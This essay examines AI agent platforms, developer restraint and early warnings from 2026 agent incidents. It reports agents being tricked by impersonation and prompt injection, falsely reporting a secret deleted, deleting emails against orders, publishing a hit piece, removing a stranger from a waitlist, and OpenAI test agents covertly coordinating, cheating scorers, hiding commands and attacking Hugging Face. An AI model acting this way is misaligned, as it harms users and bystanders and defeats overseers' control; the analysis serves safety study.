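The Commission has the better argument. According to MacRumors, the 2009 agreement requires Microsoft to give outside security programs the same level of access to Windows as its own. Microsoft could comply by moving its own security product out of the kernel and offering everyone the same safer interface. The Register (2009) reported that Microsoft had also committed to publishing interfaces for its PC operating system unless doing so created a security risk. It isn't clear whether that exception would have covered an interface that Microsoft's own antivirus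 software used.

The agreement did make the change harder, because Microsoft couldn't shut its competitors out and leave its own product where it was. The two sides had argued about this before, when Microsoft introduced PatchGuard, a protection against changes to the kernel, and offered security companies documented interfaces instead of unrestricted access. Computerwoche's *Microsoft releases first draft of PatchGuard APIs* suggests that Microsoft did this partly to satisfy European regulators.

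Microsoft's later conduct also suggests that the agreement was not the main obstacle. In *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025), Microsoft announced a July 2025 private preview that would let security companies start building products to run outside the kernel. The preview didn't force them to leave the kernel, but Microsoft could evidently offer a safer alternative while continuing to work with its competitors.

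A model provider that restricts outside agents for safety could avoid much of this dispute by applying the same restrictions to its own agent. By contrast, in April 2026 Anthropic stopped covering OpenClaw under its subscriptions for commercial reasons but continued to cover its own agent, Claude Code.

### Access without giving up control

These four cases are famous partly because something went wrong, so they are a poor guide to how much outsiders usually contribute. *Open Platform Strategies and Innovation* (Boudreau, 2010) compares two ways of opening a platform, using data on 21 handheld computing systems from 1990 to 2004. The owner can grant independent companies access to build devices for the platform. It can also give up some control of the platform itself.

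When platform owners granted more access, new devices were developed up to five times as fast, depending on how much access the owners gave and how. Giving up control also helped, but added only about a tenth as much. As a rough illustration, if access raised the number of new devices from 2 a year to 10, giving up control might raise it to 11.

Selling API access to a closed model resembles granting access to a platform, and releasing a model's weights resembles giving up control of it. If Boudreau's result carries over to AI, a provider can get most of what outsiders invent while keeping the model on its own servers. The history of agents gives this some support, since AutoGPT was built for GPT-4 and OpenClaw's prototype ran on Claude, both closed models. But Boudreau counted new devices, not the harm they did. Open weights also have benefits that such a count would miss, as Hugging Face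 found when closed models refused to help investigate a break-in.

The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain was more interested in the drawbacks of openness. *The Generative Internet* (Zittrain, 2006) defines generativity as a technology's capacity to produce "unprompted change driven by large, varied, and uncoordinated audiences". A technology is more generative if it saves a lot of effort, suits many tasks, and is easy to learn and obtain. Windows is generative even though its code is closed, because anyone can write programs for it. By the same reasoning, a closed model can be highly generative, especially in a program like OpenClaw, which users can alter by asking in plain English.

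Zittrain argues that the freedom to run code from strangers makes both invention and abuse possible. As long as people have that freedom, some of them will run malicious code. He warned that frightened consumers would choose locked-down devices, and that regulators and companies would happily supply them. He later named the iPhone as one of the first such devices.

The iPhone only partly supports that prediction. Apple kept control, as Zittrain feared, but outsiders have written a huge number of apps under its rules. His argument is stronger for ideas that a reviewer would reject or fail to understand. Apple rejected an app for wireless syncing and later adopted the idea itself. A reviewer in 2025 might well have rejected OpenClaw, with good reason, because it had shell access and no sandbox.

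Zittrain wanted a compromise between an open computer and a locked one. One proposal was an operating system with a "safe" mode and an "experimental" mode that would run new or suspicious code only in the second. An agent program could do something similar by running each new skill for a week without access to the owner's wallet or real inbox. This would catch a skill that misbehaved immediately, but not one written to wait until the week was over.

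### Where the comparison breaks down

In July 2024, Microsoft didn't see CrowdStrike's update before it reached customers and couldn't recall it. The provider of a closed model can do more, because it can change its safeguards for every customer at once.

But the provider's customers can leave more easily. Someone who disliked Apple's rules had to unlock the phone or buy another, and an app maker who lost access to Facebook's data on friendships couldn't get the same data from a competitor. An OpenClaw user only has to change a setting to switch providers, so each provider has a commercial reason to wait for its competitors to impose strict rules first.

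The bigger difference is in permissions. Facebook could remove friends' photos and work histories from the data it gave to apps because each had its own permission. A general-purpose model mostly takes in text and produces text, and no permission distinguishes a polite reminder about an invoice from a fraudulent one. The provider can try to judge each request, but it can't block the fraudulent ones by withdrawing a permission.

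The scaffold does have such a list, because it decides whether the model can use an inbox, a command line or a wallet. OpenClaw therefore resembles Chrome or Windows more than Claude does, and its maintainers could copy some of Google's rules, such as requiring every skill to declare which tools it needs. They would have less power than Google to enforce those rules, because OpenClaw's licence lets anyone remove a rule and publish the modified version.

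Even with a complete list of permissions, a reviewer could predict less about an agent than about a Chrome extension. An extension follows its code, so a reviewer who reads all of it can, in principle, work out what it will do. An agent with the same permissions may behave differently after it reads an email containing malicious instructions.

Agents create almost the same problem as Facebook's mistake over friends' data. Someone who connects an agent to their inbox also gives it messages from relatives, colleagues and customers. Those people never installed the agent and have no setting to keep their messages out of it.

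## If outsiders add agent features anyway, does a developer's restraint matter?

A developer that thinks an agent feature is unsafe can decline to build it. But Peter Steinberger built the first version of OpenClaw in an hour, so a company may reasonably wonder what it gains by holding back. The argument that it gains nothing has four steps:

1. An agent feature, such as a timer or a connection to an inbox, is cheap to build around an existing model.
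2. Because it is cheap, somebody outside the company will soon build it.
3. Withholding the feature therefore doesn't change whether it exists, only who builds it and how carefully.
4. Outsiders are usually less careful than the developer, so withholding it achieves nothing and may make things worse.

The argument that a developer's restraint doesn't matter if outsiders add agent features anyway is fairly persuasive for something as simple as a timer. It is much weaker for skills that a model gets from training, and it leaves out how many people use each version.

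### Skills that outsiders can't add cheaply

Steinberger needed only an hour because Anthropic had already trained a model that could work from a command line. Stein separates the actions an agent can take from the complexity of the goals it can pursue. The actions depend on the agent's tools, while the complexity depends on the model, how much text the model can take in at once and the agent's memory system. An outsider can write a memory system, but few outsiders can afford to train a leading model. In 2023, AutoGPT had a loop, a browser and file storage, but it still lost track of its task.

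Anthropic's launch of "computer use" in October 2024 shows how developers and outsiders divide the work. The model looks at screenshots, works out how far to move the cursor and requests clicks and keystrokes. According to Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*, teaching Claude to count pixels accurately was critical. Claude scored 14.9% on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, while the next-best model of this kind scored 7.7% and people generally score 70–75%. Customers had to provide the computer themselves, as Willison (2024) pointed out in *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability*. Writing the software to connect it to the model took little effort, but with the next-best model the resulting agent would have scored only about half as well on OSWorld.

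A developer can hold back long-running agents by not training its models for long tasks, but this is hard to do selectively. Anthropic trained Claude to use just a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and was surprised by how quickly the skill carried over to other software. Training a model for long programming jobs probably helps it run errands too. A developer that sells a strong coding model through its API has already supplied most of what a personal assistant needs, so declining to launch its own assistant is a weak form of restraint.

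### OpenAI's delay of Operator

OpenAI delayed Operator, an agent that could use a web browser, apparently because of worries about prompt injection, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is reportedly planning AI agent "Operator" for January launch* (2024, updated January 2025).

Anthropic and Microsoft had already released agents. Landymore writes in *There's a Fascinating Reason OpenAI Is Afraid to Launch Its AI-Powered "Agents"* that some OpenAI employees were reportedly taken aback by Anthropic's "laissez faire" attitude, because it had acknowledged the danger but mostly just advised programmers to keep Claude away from sensitive data. The Decoder reports that Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, criticised Anthropic for launching without proper safeguards and said OpenAI would have received "tons of hate" for doing the same.

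OpenAI released Operator later that January, about three months after Anthropic's launch. In the meantime, any programmer with access to Anthropic's API could build a computer-using agent on Claude. The missing feature was therefore supplied by a competitor that had trained its own model. Nobody seems to have counted the agents that outsiders built with that feature, so it is hard to know how much they offset OpenAI's caution.

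The delay probably spared some ChatGPT users an unreliable early agent, but OpenAI didn't solve prompt injection in that time or in the following year. In the 2026 CLAWSAFETY tests, attacks still succeeded in 40% of cases against the most resistant model in OpenClaw.

### Does a launch bring copies sooner?

A developer's restraint can matter even if outsiders would eventually build the feature anyway, because a launch can lead them to build it sooner. Hugging Face copied OpenAI's Deep Research in two days, and programmers copied Manus in about one. If the originals had launched later, the copies would have come later too. A launch by a well-known company also makes a product look respectable to cautious businesses and gives competitors a reason to fund their own.

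A developer's restraint can also encourage outsiders. Steinberger, for instance, built his assistant only because the big companies hadn't produced one that satisfied him. Restraint delays outsiders who are waiting for a design to copy, but it may speed up those who are waiting to see whether the company will build an agent itself.

### How many people does each version reach?

In January 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, which is roughly Claude Code for people who don't program. *OpenClaw (aka Clawdbot) and the AI Threshold Effect* (Xiao, Zhao and Wu, 2026) reports that Anthropic built it after noticing that people were using Claude Code to organise folders and tag photos. Cowork could open only the folders its user had chosen, and it asked for confirmation before destructive actions. Unlike OpenClaw, it had no unrestricted command line and didn't run permanently in the background.

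Anthropic's limits didn't stop anyone from running an always-on agent, but they did determine what people got by default. An office worker who opened Cowork got the confirmations automatically. Using OpenClaw meant installing it, connecting it to a model and usually paying for every token. Xiao and colleagues estimate that this cost $300–750 a month for people who didn't manage their spending carefully, and about $70 for those who did. They invest in AI start-ups and wrote partly to attract founders, but their estimates are consistent with Anthropic's prices at the time.

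These obstacles keep the number of outside agents down. OpenClaw had perhaps 135,000 running copies around April 2026. By comparison, ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026).

Comparing those two numbers directly would be misleading, because most of a developer's customers ignore most of its features. In July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, which could browse the web and complete tasks on its own computer. The Information reports that the agent peaked at four million weekly users, all paying subscribers, when 680 million people used ChatGPT each week. A few months later it had fewer than one million. The Information's source said people didn't quite know what to do with it.

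Withholding ChatGPT Agent would have kept it from about 0.6% of OpenAI's users at most. Users had to select Agent mode themselves, as Sherwood News noted, and the share might have been very different if OpenAI had switched it on for everyone. A developer may therefore limit exposure nearly as much by leaving a risky feature off by default as by not offering it.

### Two kinds of risk

Suppose 100 million people would use a developer's always-on agent if it launched one, while outsiders' agents serve 1 million people either way. Each person's agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a serious accident, such as deleting somebody's files. There will be about 10,100 accidents a year if the developer launches and about 100 if it holds back, so restraint prevents 99% of them.

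This assumes that outsiders' agents are no more dangerous than the developer's, and that none of the disappointed customers switch to them. Let k be how many times as risky an outside agent is, and m the fraction of the developer's customers who switch to one if the developer holds back. Restraint reduces the number of accidents only if

m × k < 1

If outside agents are five times as risky, restraint helps as long as fewer than one in five customers switch to them. With 5% switching, accidents fall from 10,500 to 3,000. With 30% switching, they rise to 15,500. Restraint can therefore be a mistake when outsiders are less careful, but only if many customers switch. OpenClaw's cost and difficulty make switching unlikely for most ChatGPT users, though programmers are more likely to switch.

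Outsiders aren't always less careful, either. In ClawsBench, Google's small Gemini model acted unsafely more often in Google's own scaffold than in OpenClaw.

Now suppose a single agent could cause a disaster, for instance by starting an attack that spreads from computer to computer. Two disasters might be little worse than one, so the chance of at least one matters most. The table shows this chance, calculated as for the Freysa game but with agents in place of attempts. Each agent has an independent chance q of causing the disaster.

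| Chance per agent (q) | Developer launches: 101 million agents | Developer holds back: 1 million agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | Almost 100% | 63% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 9.6% | 0.1% |

In the top row, the outsiders' agents alone make the disaster nearly certain, so restraint removes almost none of the risk. People who call restraint futile usually have this situation in mind. In the bottom row, restraint removes about 99% of the risk, even though one agent is enough to cause the disaster. Restraint is useless only if the outsiders' agents alone would probably cause the harm.

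A developer's restraint is least likely to matter when somebody wants to cause harm, because attackers look for whichever agent suits them, while accidents happen to users more or less at random. If ten people intend to misuse an always-on agent and all ten can install an outsider's version, there are ten attackers whether or not the developer launches its own. The group behind the espionage campaign that Anthropic stopped in 2025 had built its own system around Claude Code and would have had little need for a consumer assistant.

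Some harms, by contrast, occur only when many agents act at once. Stein describes agents flooding emergency phone lines meant for people, or causing a bank run by withdrawing money at the same time. Stein considers such risks mostly theoretical so far. If they became real, restraint by the company with the most users would be especially valuable, because a million outside agents might be too few to cause the problem.

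### The safety case for releasing early

Restraint may also be harmful where it works. Some AI safety researchers have argued since 2023 that if people hold back from building agents, unused potential builds up and somebody later releases it all at once. Suppose each year's new model adds 10 points to what a well-built agent could do, but nobody builds a good agent for three years. The first person to build one then releases 30 points of improvement within weeks. If people had been building agents all along, the improvement would have come in three steps of 10 points, with a year after each to notice failures and respond.

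Supporters also argue that early work uses up the easy improvements, so progress is slower later, when researchers have more powerful systems to study and governments take the risks more seriously. If speeding up agent development by ten days now slows it by four days later, the trade is worthwhile only if a later day is worth more than two and a half days now, which supporters think it could be. They have generally been more confident about publishing what agents can do than about deliberately speeding up development, and a developer can publish test results without selling the agent it tested.

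OpenClaw gives the argument only weak support. It spread around the world in about two months, but Xiao and colleagues judge that in mid-2025 models were too unreliable and expensive for an always-on assistant, and that Claude Opus 4.5 changed this in November. If they are right, little unused potential had built up before OpenClaw appeared. METR's comparison of scaffolds also counts against the argument. Claude Code and Codex did no better than METR's simple scaffolds, so there may be little unused skill left for a better scaffold to release. Agents' access could still grow suddenly, because millions of people have inboxes and bank accounts that they haven't yet connected to an agent.

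Critics object that investors and competitors who see what early agents can do may spend far more than they otherwise would, and that programmers who have practised on weak models will get more out of strong ones. In that case, early release would speed up the later period as well, and the four days would not be regained. The argument for early release also assumes that the next step won't be disastrous. Nobody has measured how much early agents speed up later progress, so the disagreement rests mostly on judgement.

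One original reason for optimism has weakened. Agents like AutoGPT planned in short written steps that a person could read, and supporters thought this made them a comparatively safe way to build powerful AI. Critics expected developers to train models directly on long tasks instead, which would move more of the planning into the model. Developers have since done a lot of this training, as Cursor did with Kimi.

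Anthropic made a more specific case for early release when it launched computer use. Its models then needed only the safeguards of AI Safety Level 2, a fairly low level in the company's system. Anthropic reasoned that computer use mainly made it easier for a model to apply skills it already had. It argued that adding computer use while models were still weak, rather than waiting until they could do serious damage, would let it start dealing with safety problems "before the stakes are too high".

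The early mistakes were minor. While Anthropic was recording demonstrations, Claude accidentally stopped a screen recording and lost all the footage. Another time, it left a programming task to look at photos of Yellowstone National Park. Anthropic also took some precautions, such as steering Claude away from posting on social media and using government websites.

The argument for taking small steps is good, but it depends on solving the problems before models become much stronger. Anthropic named prompt injection as a concern at the launch, and the attack still works. The launch also put pressure on competitors. According to Landymore, OpenAI was among the first companies to work on agents, so the launch can't have started the race. But once Anthropic had launched, customers could go elsewhere while OpenAI worked on safeguards.

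### Restraint by degree

By 2026, developers were already offering long-running agents, so their remaining restraint is mostly about how much those agents can do. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) announced agents that keep working in the cloud while their users are away. In September, the company launched Dots, always-on personal agents that can send emails and make purchases. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta's Muse and an assistant from the start-up Instinct as competitors.

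| | OpenAI's Dots | OpenClaw's standard installation |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | Always on | A timer prompts the agent, usually every 30 minutes |
| Where it works | Its own cloud computer and the apps the user connects | The owner's computer or a rented server |
| Approval | The user sets what it may do alone, and a separate check runs before it acts | Commands run without approval |
| Money | A security check for every purchase with ChatGPT Wallet | An agent with a wallet key can pay without approval unless the owner adds a limit |
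| Who can use it | Subscribers at $100 a month in September, and at $20 from December | Anyone who can install it |

The details about a dot's computer and permissions come from OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). Dots and OpenClaw hardly differ in how long they can run. Two years earlier, the ability to run that long would have looked like the boldest feature of either. The remaining differences are in permissions and money.

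In July 2025, OpenAI trained ChatGPT Agent to ask before making purchases and to refuse high-risk tasks such as banking, Sherwood News reported. Outsiders were already giving agents cryptocurrency wallets and publishing payment tools, and OpenAI's caution didn't stop them. It may still have prevented many accidents among ChatGPT's users, who far outnumbered the people installing those tools.

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet in November 2026. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) explains that users review the items and the total, then approve the purchase with a check such as a fingerprint scan. The agent never sees the card number. Purchases keep the card's existing protections for eligible disputes, whereas nobody can cancel a cryptocurrency payment. OpenAI built the wallet with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, partnerships that a hobbyist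 would struggle to arrange. If the wallet attracts people who would otherwise have given an agent a private key, launching it could be safer than holding it back.

These limits may not last, because OpenAI expects to let users delegate more of their purchases over time. Other companies can impose limits too, and Steele notes that some retailers have banned agents from their sites.

A slow launch can reflect cost rather than caution. OpenAI told reporters that it had used the months with $100 subscribers to make Dots more reliable, but it had also called the agents "compute-heavy", and Forlini reports that cheaper models made the wider launch possible. A limit set because of cost will disappear when the cost falls, even if the agents are no safer.

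TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, and less than a day later launched Dots on the existing GPT-6 Astra. If the aim is to limit what outsiders can do, OpenAI was right to hold back the model rather than the agent feature. A programmer can add a timer to GPT-6 Astra in an afternoon, but outsiders can't do the same with a stronger model until OpenAI or a competitor releases one.

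## Do outsiders' experiments give useful early warning?

When Anthropic released its computer use feature, it hoped to start working on the safety problems while its models were still weak. Hobbyists might provide the same benefit without any company planning it. They connect agents to inboxes and public accounts months before a cautious business would, usually with little at stake. They also like to post about what goes wrong. A developer that reads those posts could fix a fault before offering the same feature to 100 million people.

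Accidents in outsiders' experiments can also point to faults in commercial products. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) reports that companies often build their private agents using ideas from open-source projects such as OpenClaw, or start with direct copies of the projects' code.

But an early accident is a useful warning only if it passes four tests:

1. It happens while the stakes are low.
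2. Somebody notices it and tells people who can act.
3. Those people can trace the cause to the model, the scaffold or the user, since each needs a different repair.
4. Somebody makes the repair before agents with more access run into the same fault.

These tests could also apply to Moltbook's exposed database and the emptied crypto wallets, but four other cases from 2026 show more clearly where warnings get lost.

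### Six agents and twenty researchers

The most careful of these experiments took place in February. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six OpenClaw agents on isolated virtual machines. Four used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and two Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts, persistent memory, access to a Discord server and an unrestricted command line. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make them misbehave.

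Many of the eleven case studies concern whom an agent obeys. One researcher invented an urgent deadline and got an agent he did not own to hand over a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. Another agent refused to reveal a Social Security number from an email when someone asked for it directly, but sent the whole email, including the number and bank details, when asked for that instead.

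An attacker also changed his Discord display name to match the owner's. In the channel where he had already been talking to the agent, it detected that his permanent user ID didn't match the owner's. In a new private channel, the agent had no record of the earlier conversation and accepted him as the owner. He got it to delete its memory and settings files and give him administrative control.

Agents also misreported what they had done. A researcher emailed a secret to an agent called Ash, then asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting email. The researcher twice approved wiping the email set-up on Ash's own machine. Ash did so, which left its owner unable to use the set-up, and reported that the secret was gone. The message was still in the mailbox on the email provider's website.

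The damage was small. When a researcher told two agents to keep replying to each other, they did so for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, which would cost about 30 cents at Claude Opus 4.5's input price. Observers also watched the experiment closely, and Shapira and colleagues published the full Discord conversations.

Shapira and colleagues could also trace some of the causes. Writing the owner's permanent Discord ID into the agent's instructions would partly protect against the display-name trick. They consider prompt injection a deeper problem, because a model receives instructions and ordinary text in the same stream of tokens and can't reliably tell them apart.

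It is harder to say how much of the trouble came from the models. The Kimi agents and the Claude agents were on different servers, and researchers tried different attacks on each group, so the study can't show which model was safer. The study aimed to prove that faults exist, which takes only one example of each, rather than to estimate failure rates.

Five further attacks failed. One agent refused to forge the sender's address on an email, however the researcher reframed the request, and another rejected more than 14 variations on fake system commands. In another case, an agent warned a second agent that a researcher's requests looked like social engineering, an attempt to trick an agent into giving away access. The second agent then became more cautious.

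The study gives less evidence about agents that run unattended, because OpenClaw's timers often failed during the two weeks and people started most of the agents' actions. Even after an upgrade, the agents rarely used their timers to pursue a goal unless someone told them to.

### The instruction that disappeared

Later that month Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment, asked her OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. It began deleting emails. Willison (2026) reproduces her account and a screenshot in which she sends four messages in three minutes, from "What's going on?" to "STOP OPENCLAW", while the agent carries on. She had to run to her Mac mini to stop it.

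Yue explained that the inbox's size triggered compaction, and the summary that replaced the agent's history left out her instruction to wait.

She had first tried the agent on a small "toy" inbox, as people who make the hopeful argument recommend, and it worked well. The test was safe partly because the inbox was small, but an inbox that small couldn't reveal this fault. Suppose an agent can take in 200,000 tokens and each email uses 500. A test inbox of 100 emails fills a quarter of that and never triggers compaction, whereas a real inbox of 1,000 emails triggers it at least twice.

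Her explanation also leaves some questions open. Shapira and colleagues describe a step in OpenClaw that prompts the agent to save important information before compaction. If Yue's copy had that step, the model either didn't save her instruction or didn't use what it had saved, so it was partly at fault. Yue had deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her saying she might have missed one and hadn't worked that part out yet.

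The most dependable fix is for the scaffold itself to hold each deletion until the user approves it, because then the rule can't be lost when the agent's history is summarized. OpenClaw users can turn on approvals, but six months after Yue's accident the standard installation still ran commands without them.

Another warning about giving OpenClaw a real account came from a software engineer, Chris Boyd. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that he connected it to his iMessage account and it sent more than 500 unwanted messages. Steinberger had already said that the program was unfinished.

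### An attack on a volunteer

Yue lost her own emails, but other people's experiments can harm people who never agreed to take part. Scott Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a free charting library for the programming language Python. In February he rejected a code change from an account called MJ Rathbun because the project requires a human to be involved in new contributions. The account belonged to an OpenClaw agent, which published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and gatekeeping. It later posted an apology.

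The post persuaded some people. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimates that a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked to the agent's blog rather than his. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations from him that it admitted AI had invented.

At first, nobody knew whether a person had told the agent to attack him. OpenClaw agents have a "soul" file that describes their personality, and the default version describes the file to the agent as "yours to evolve". The agent might have rewritten its file until it saw a rejected contribution as an attack on its purpose. Willison thought an OpenClaw agent could plausibly have acted alone, but noted that its owner could just as easily have prompted the attack.

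Shambaugh argues that it makes little difference whether the owner ordered the attack or the agent drifted into it by editing its soul file, because either way someone can now harass people on a large scale without being identified. He is right about the harm, but the two cases need different fixes. If the owner ordered the attack, the model should have refused and the owner should be held responsible. If the agent drifted into it, the scaffold should stop the agent from changing its soul file without approval.

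According to a later post by Shambaugh, reproduced on the Longterm Wiki, the owner eventually came forward anonymously and described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated machine with its own accounts, which protected the owner's data but did not protect Shambaugh. The owner had switched between models from several providers so that no company could see all of the agent's activity. The owner also left the agent running for six days after the attack and did not explain why.

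This was a poor warning by the third test. The only people who noticed the harm had no access to the records, and the person who had them stayed silent. Nobody appears to have attributed a change in OpenClaw or in any model to the episode.

### The gym waiting list

In August, Australia's ABC News reported that a man called Andrew had asked OpenClaw, running on Claude, to book gym classes. The agent found it could book further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class, and the agent removed the person who was first.

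The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* explains that the booking system let people make reservations or join waiting lists only for themselves, but didn't check who was cancelling. When Andrew told the agent to undo the removal, the system correctly blocked it from adding someone else to the list, so the agent couldn't put the stranger back. Nobody seems to have told the stranger what happened.

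The accounts disagree about whether Andrew asked to move up the queue before the cancellation. The Next Web says the cancellation came first. In the ABC report, as quoted in Schneier's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026), he first asked whether the agent could move him to the top, and Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) gives the same order. The security researcher Florian Roth, whom The Next Web cites, blames the request because the gym offered no legitimate way to jump the queue, but that argument fails if the cancellation came first.

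Andrew works for a company that sells AI products, so some of Schneier's readers suspected him of exaggerating what agents can do. Without a log, outsiders can't settle either question.

### What changed afterwards

| Case | Were the stakes low? | Could people trace the cause? | What followed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agents of Chaos* | Yes, mostly isolated machines and willing participants | Partly, with published conversations | Proposed repairs, and new evidence for other researchers |
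| Yue's inbox | Low for everyone but her | Mostly to compaction | No change to the default on approvals |
| Matplotlib | Not for Shambaugh | No, because the owner held the records | The owner came forward anonymously |
| Gym waiting list | Fairly low | To the booking system, but not to model or user | Official advice within a day, and a report to the software's maker |

The gym case has the clearest official response. The day after the ABC report, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber-security agency, published advice citing the incident (ASD, 2026). The agency tells individuals to keep agents to low-risk tasks, avoid giving them broad access and review their actions, especially where other people could be affected. It also asks companies to test their online services for similar flaws. ASD had already warned about agents finding loopholes of this kind, so the incident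 mainly added a new example to existing advice.

Andrew also had the agent draft an email reporting the flaw to the booking software's maker, and he approved it. That is the right way to give a warning, but the company told the ABC that it doesn't discuss specific security matters, so the public can't tell whether it fixed the flaw.

Researchers have been more responsive. ClawsBench and CLAWSAFETY appeared within months of OpenClaw's rise, and Li and colleagues cite both in AutoRedClaw. An agent can do harm in ClawsBench by deleting protected emails, much as Yue's agent did. But researchers might well have written the same tests without her accident, and OpenClaw's popularity probably better explains their interest.

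Improvements to OpenClaw are just as hard to attribute. Macquarie University's *OpenClaw and the security risks of AI frenzy* says Steinberger has made security the main priority for its future. Current versions keep an unknown sender's messages away from the agent, which would have blocked some approaches like those that worked in *Agents of Chaos*. But security specialists were also warning the project, so a fix that matches one warning may well have been prompted by another. Krebs on Security (2026), for example, relays a warning from the security tester Jamieson O'Reilly that badly configured control pages exposed users' passwords and keys to anyone on the internet.

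### Failures inside OpenAI

Some of the most serious agent failures of 2026 happened at OpenAI, which controlled the model, the scaffold and the logs. The July break-in at Hugging Face is the best documented, thanks to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must use a particular software flaw to break into a program and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Some tasks were impossible because nobody could exploit the flaw, and agents given these tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but the agents shared a store of software packages. On 8 July one agent started a message board there by creating folders whose names contained the messages.

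Within hours, agents had worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could produce the right answer to any task. But they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating, so they didn't just submit the answers. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get past this check, which METR understands OpenAI didn't have. On 11 July they attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. About 1,200 agents used the board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

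Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, which is far better evidence than anyone has for the gym or Matplotlib cases. But they had to rely on AI agents to read the transcripts, and those agents were often unreliable. OpenAI chose the dates they could investigate, which excluded earlier incidents during training. It could also remove non-public information from the report.

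The break-in also had early warnings. The activity leading up to it began in May, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026) quotes the company's admission that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI had the signals on its own computers about two months before the attack and didn't act on them in time. Fortune reports that OpenAI afterwards began watching agents' reasoning, tools and actions more closely. That change can be traced to the incident, but by then the harm was no longer minor.

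Outsiders exposed another failure in September. A group led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how the deleted pages were rebuilt from the wiki's edit history. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had known about the episode for weeks without telling the public. OpenAI acknowledged this the day after the group published its findings and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour.

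### Had anyone seen it coming?

*Agents of Chaos* contains a faint preview of the message board. Without being asked, the two agents that talked for nine days designed a protocol for coordinating with each other and wrote it up as a skill. But a researcher had told them to talk, whereas OpenAI's agents found each other without permission and organised hundreds of others around a shared aim.

The gym agent is a closer match, since it also found and exploited a missing check to get what its user wanted. But ABC News published the story on 10 August, four weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, so it came too late to warn OpenAI.

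Some of the outside evidence would have been falsely reassuring. In February an agent refused to forge an email address because doing so is "unethical and often illegal". In July, METR found agents joining an attack on a real company although they had recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their task. A stranger's request for help with a trick tests an agent very differently from an impossible task with a score attached. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* also tended to stop and ask for instructions, whereas many of those in July ran on what OpenAI calls a "highly-persistent internal model".

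Outsiders could not have tested that model, because OpenAI hadn't released it. Hobbyists are often the first to give an agent a particular tool or permission, but the developer is the first to run the strongest model. A developer can therefore learn about problems with inboxes and approvals from hobbyists' accidents, but much less about what its next model will do with an impossible task. The wiki case suggests that outsiders can also help by noticing failures that reach the public internet and making the developer disclose them.

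### Better records of small accidents

Outsiders rarely keep the logs that an investigation needs, and *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* describes a shortage of tools for finding out why an agent misbehaved. The scaffold could keep these logs, because every instruction and tool call passes through it. If it kept a permanent log, as DeepSeek's does, the record would be complete even if the owner switched between providers. The agent must not be able to edit this log. In about 7% of the transcripts in METR's investigation, an agent disguised commands it ran, though only on a small scale.

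The harm to bystanders is a more serious objection. Shambaugh and the person at the gym bore the risk without getting any of the benefit, and what developers learn doesn't compensate them. Careful experiments can avoid most of this harm. Andrew's agent could have tested the cancellation flaw on a second account of his own, with the gym's permission. Even in *Agents of Chaos*, a laboratory study, Ash named six researchers in a public post without their consent. A careful experiment would use invented people and block the agent from posting outside the test environment.

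Vivid stories are also a bad guide to how often agents fail. 404 Media's *Ars Technica pulls article with AI fabricated quotes about AI generated article* warns that people are overhyping and misrepresenting agents. The number of stories depends on how many agents are running (N), how often each one fails (p) and how often a failure gets publicity (r):

stories = N × p × r

Ten stories about failures among a million agents could reflect 1,000 failures or only 10. There would be 1,000 if 1 agent in 1,000 failed and 1 failure in 100 was publicized, and 10 if 1 agent in 100,000 failed and every failure was publicized.

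A count of incidents has the same weakness if nobody knows how many agents were in use. OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* describes a study that found 698 incidents in public transcripts and a fivefold rise in six months. If the number of agents rose tenfold in that time, each agent became half as likely to cause an incident. But developers can often fix a fault without knowing how common it is. One case was enough to show that an instruction to wait can disappear during compaction, and a scaffold's author can fix that.

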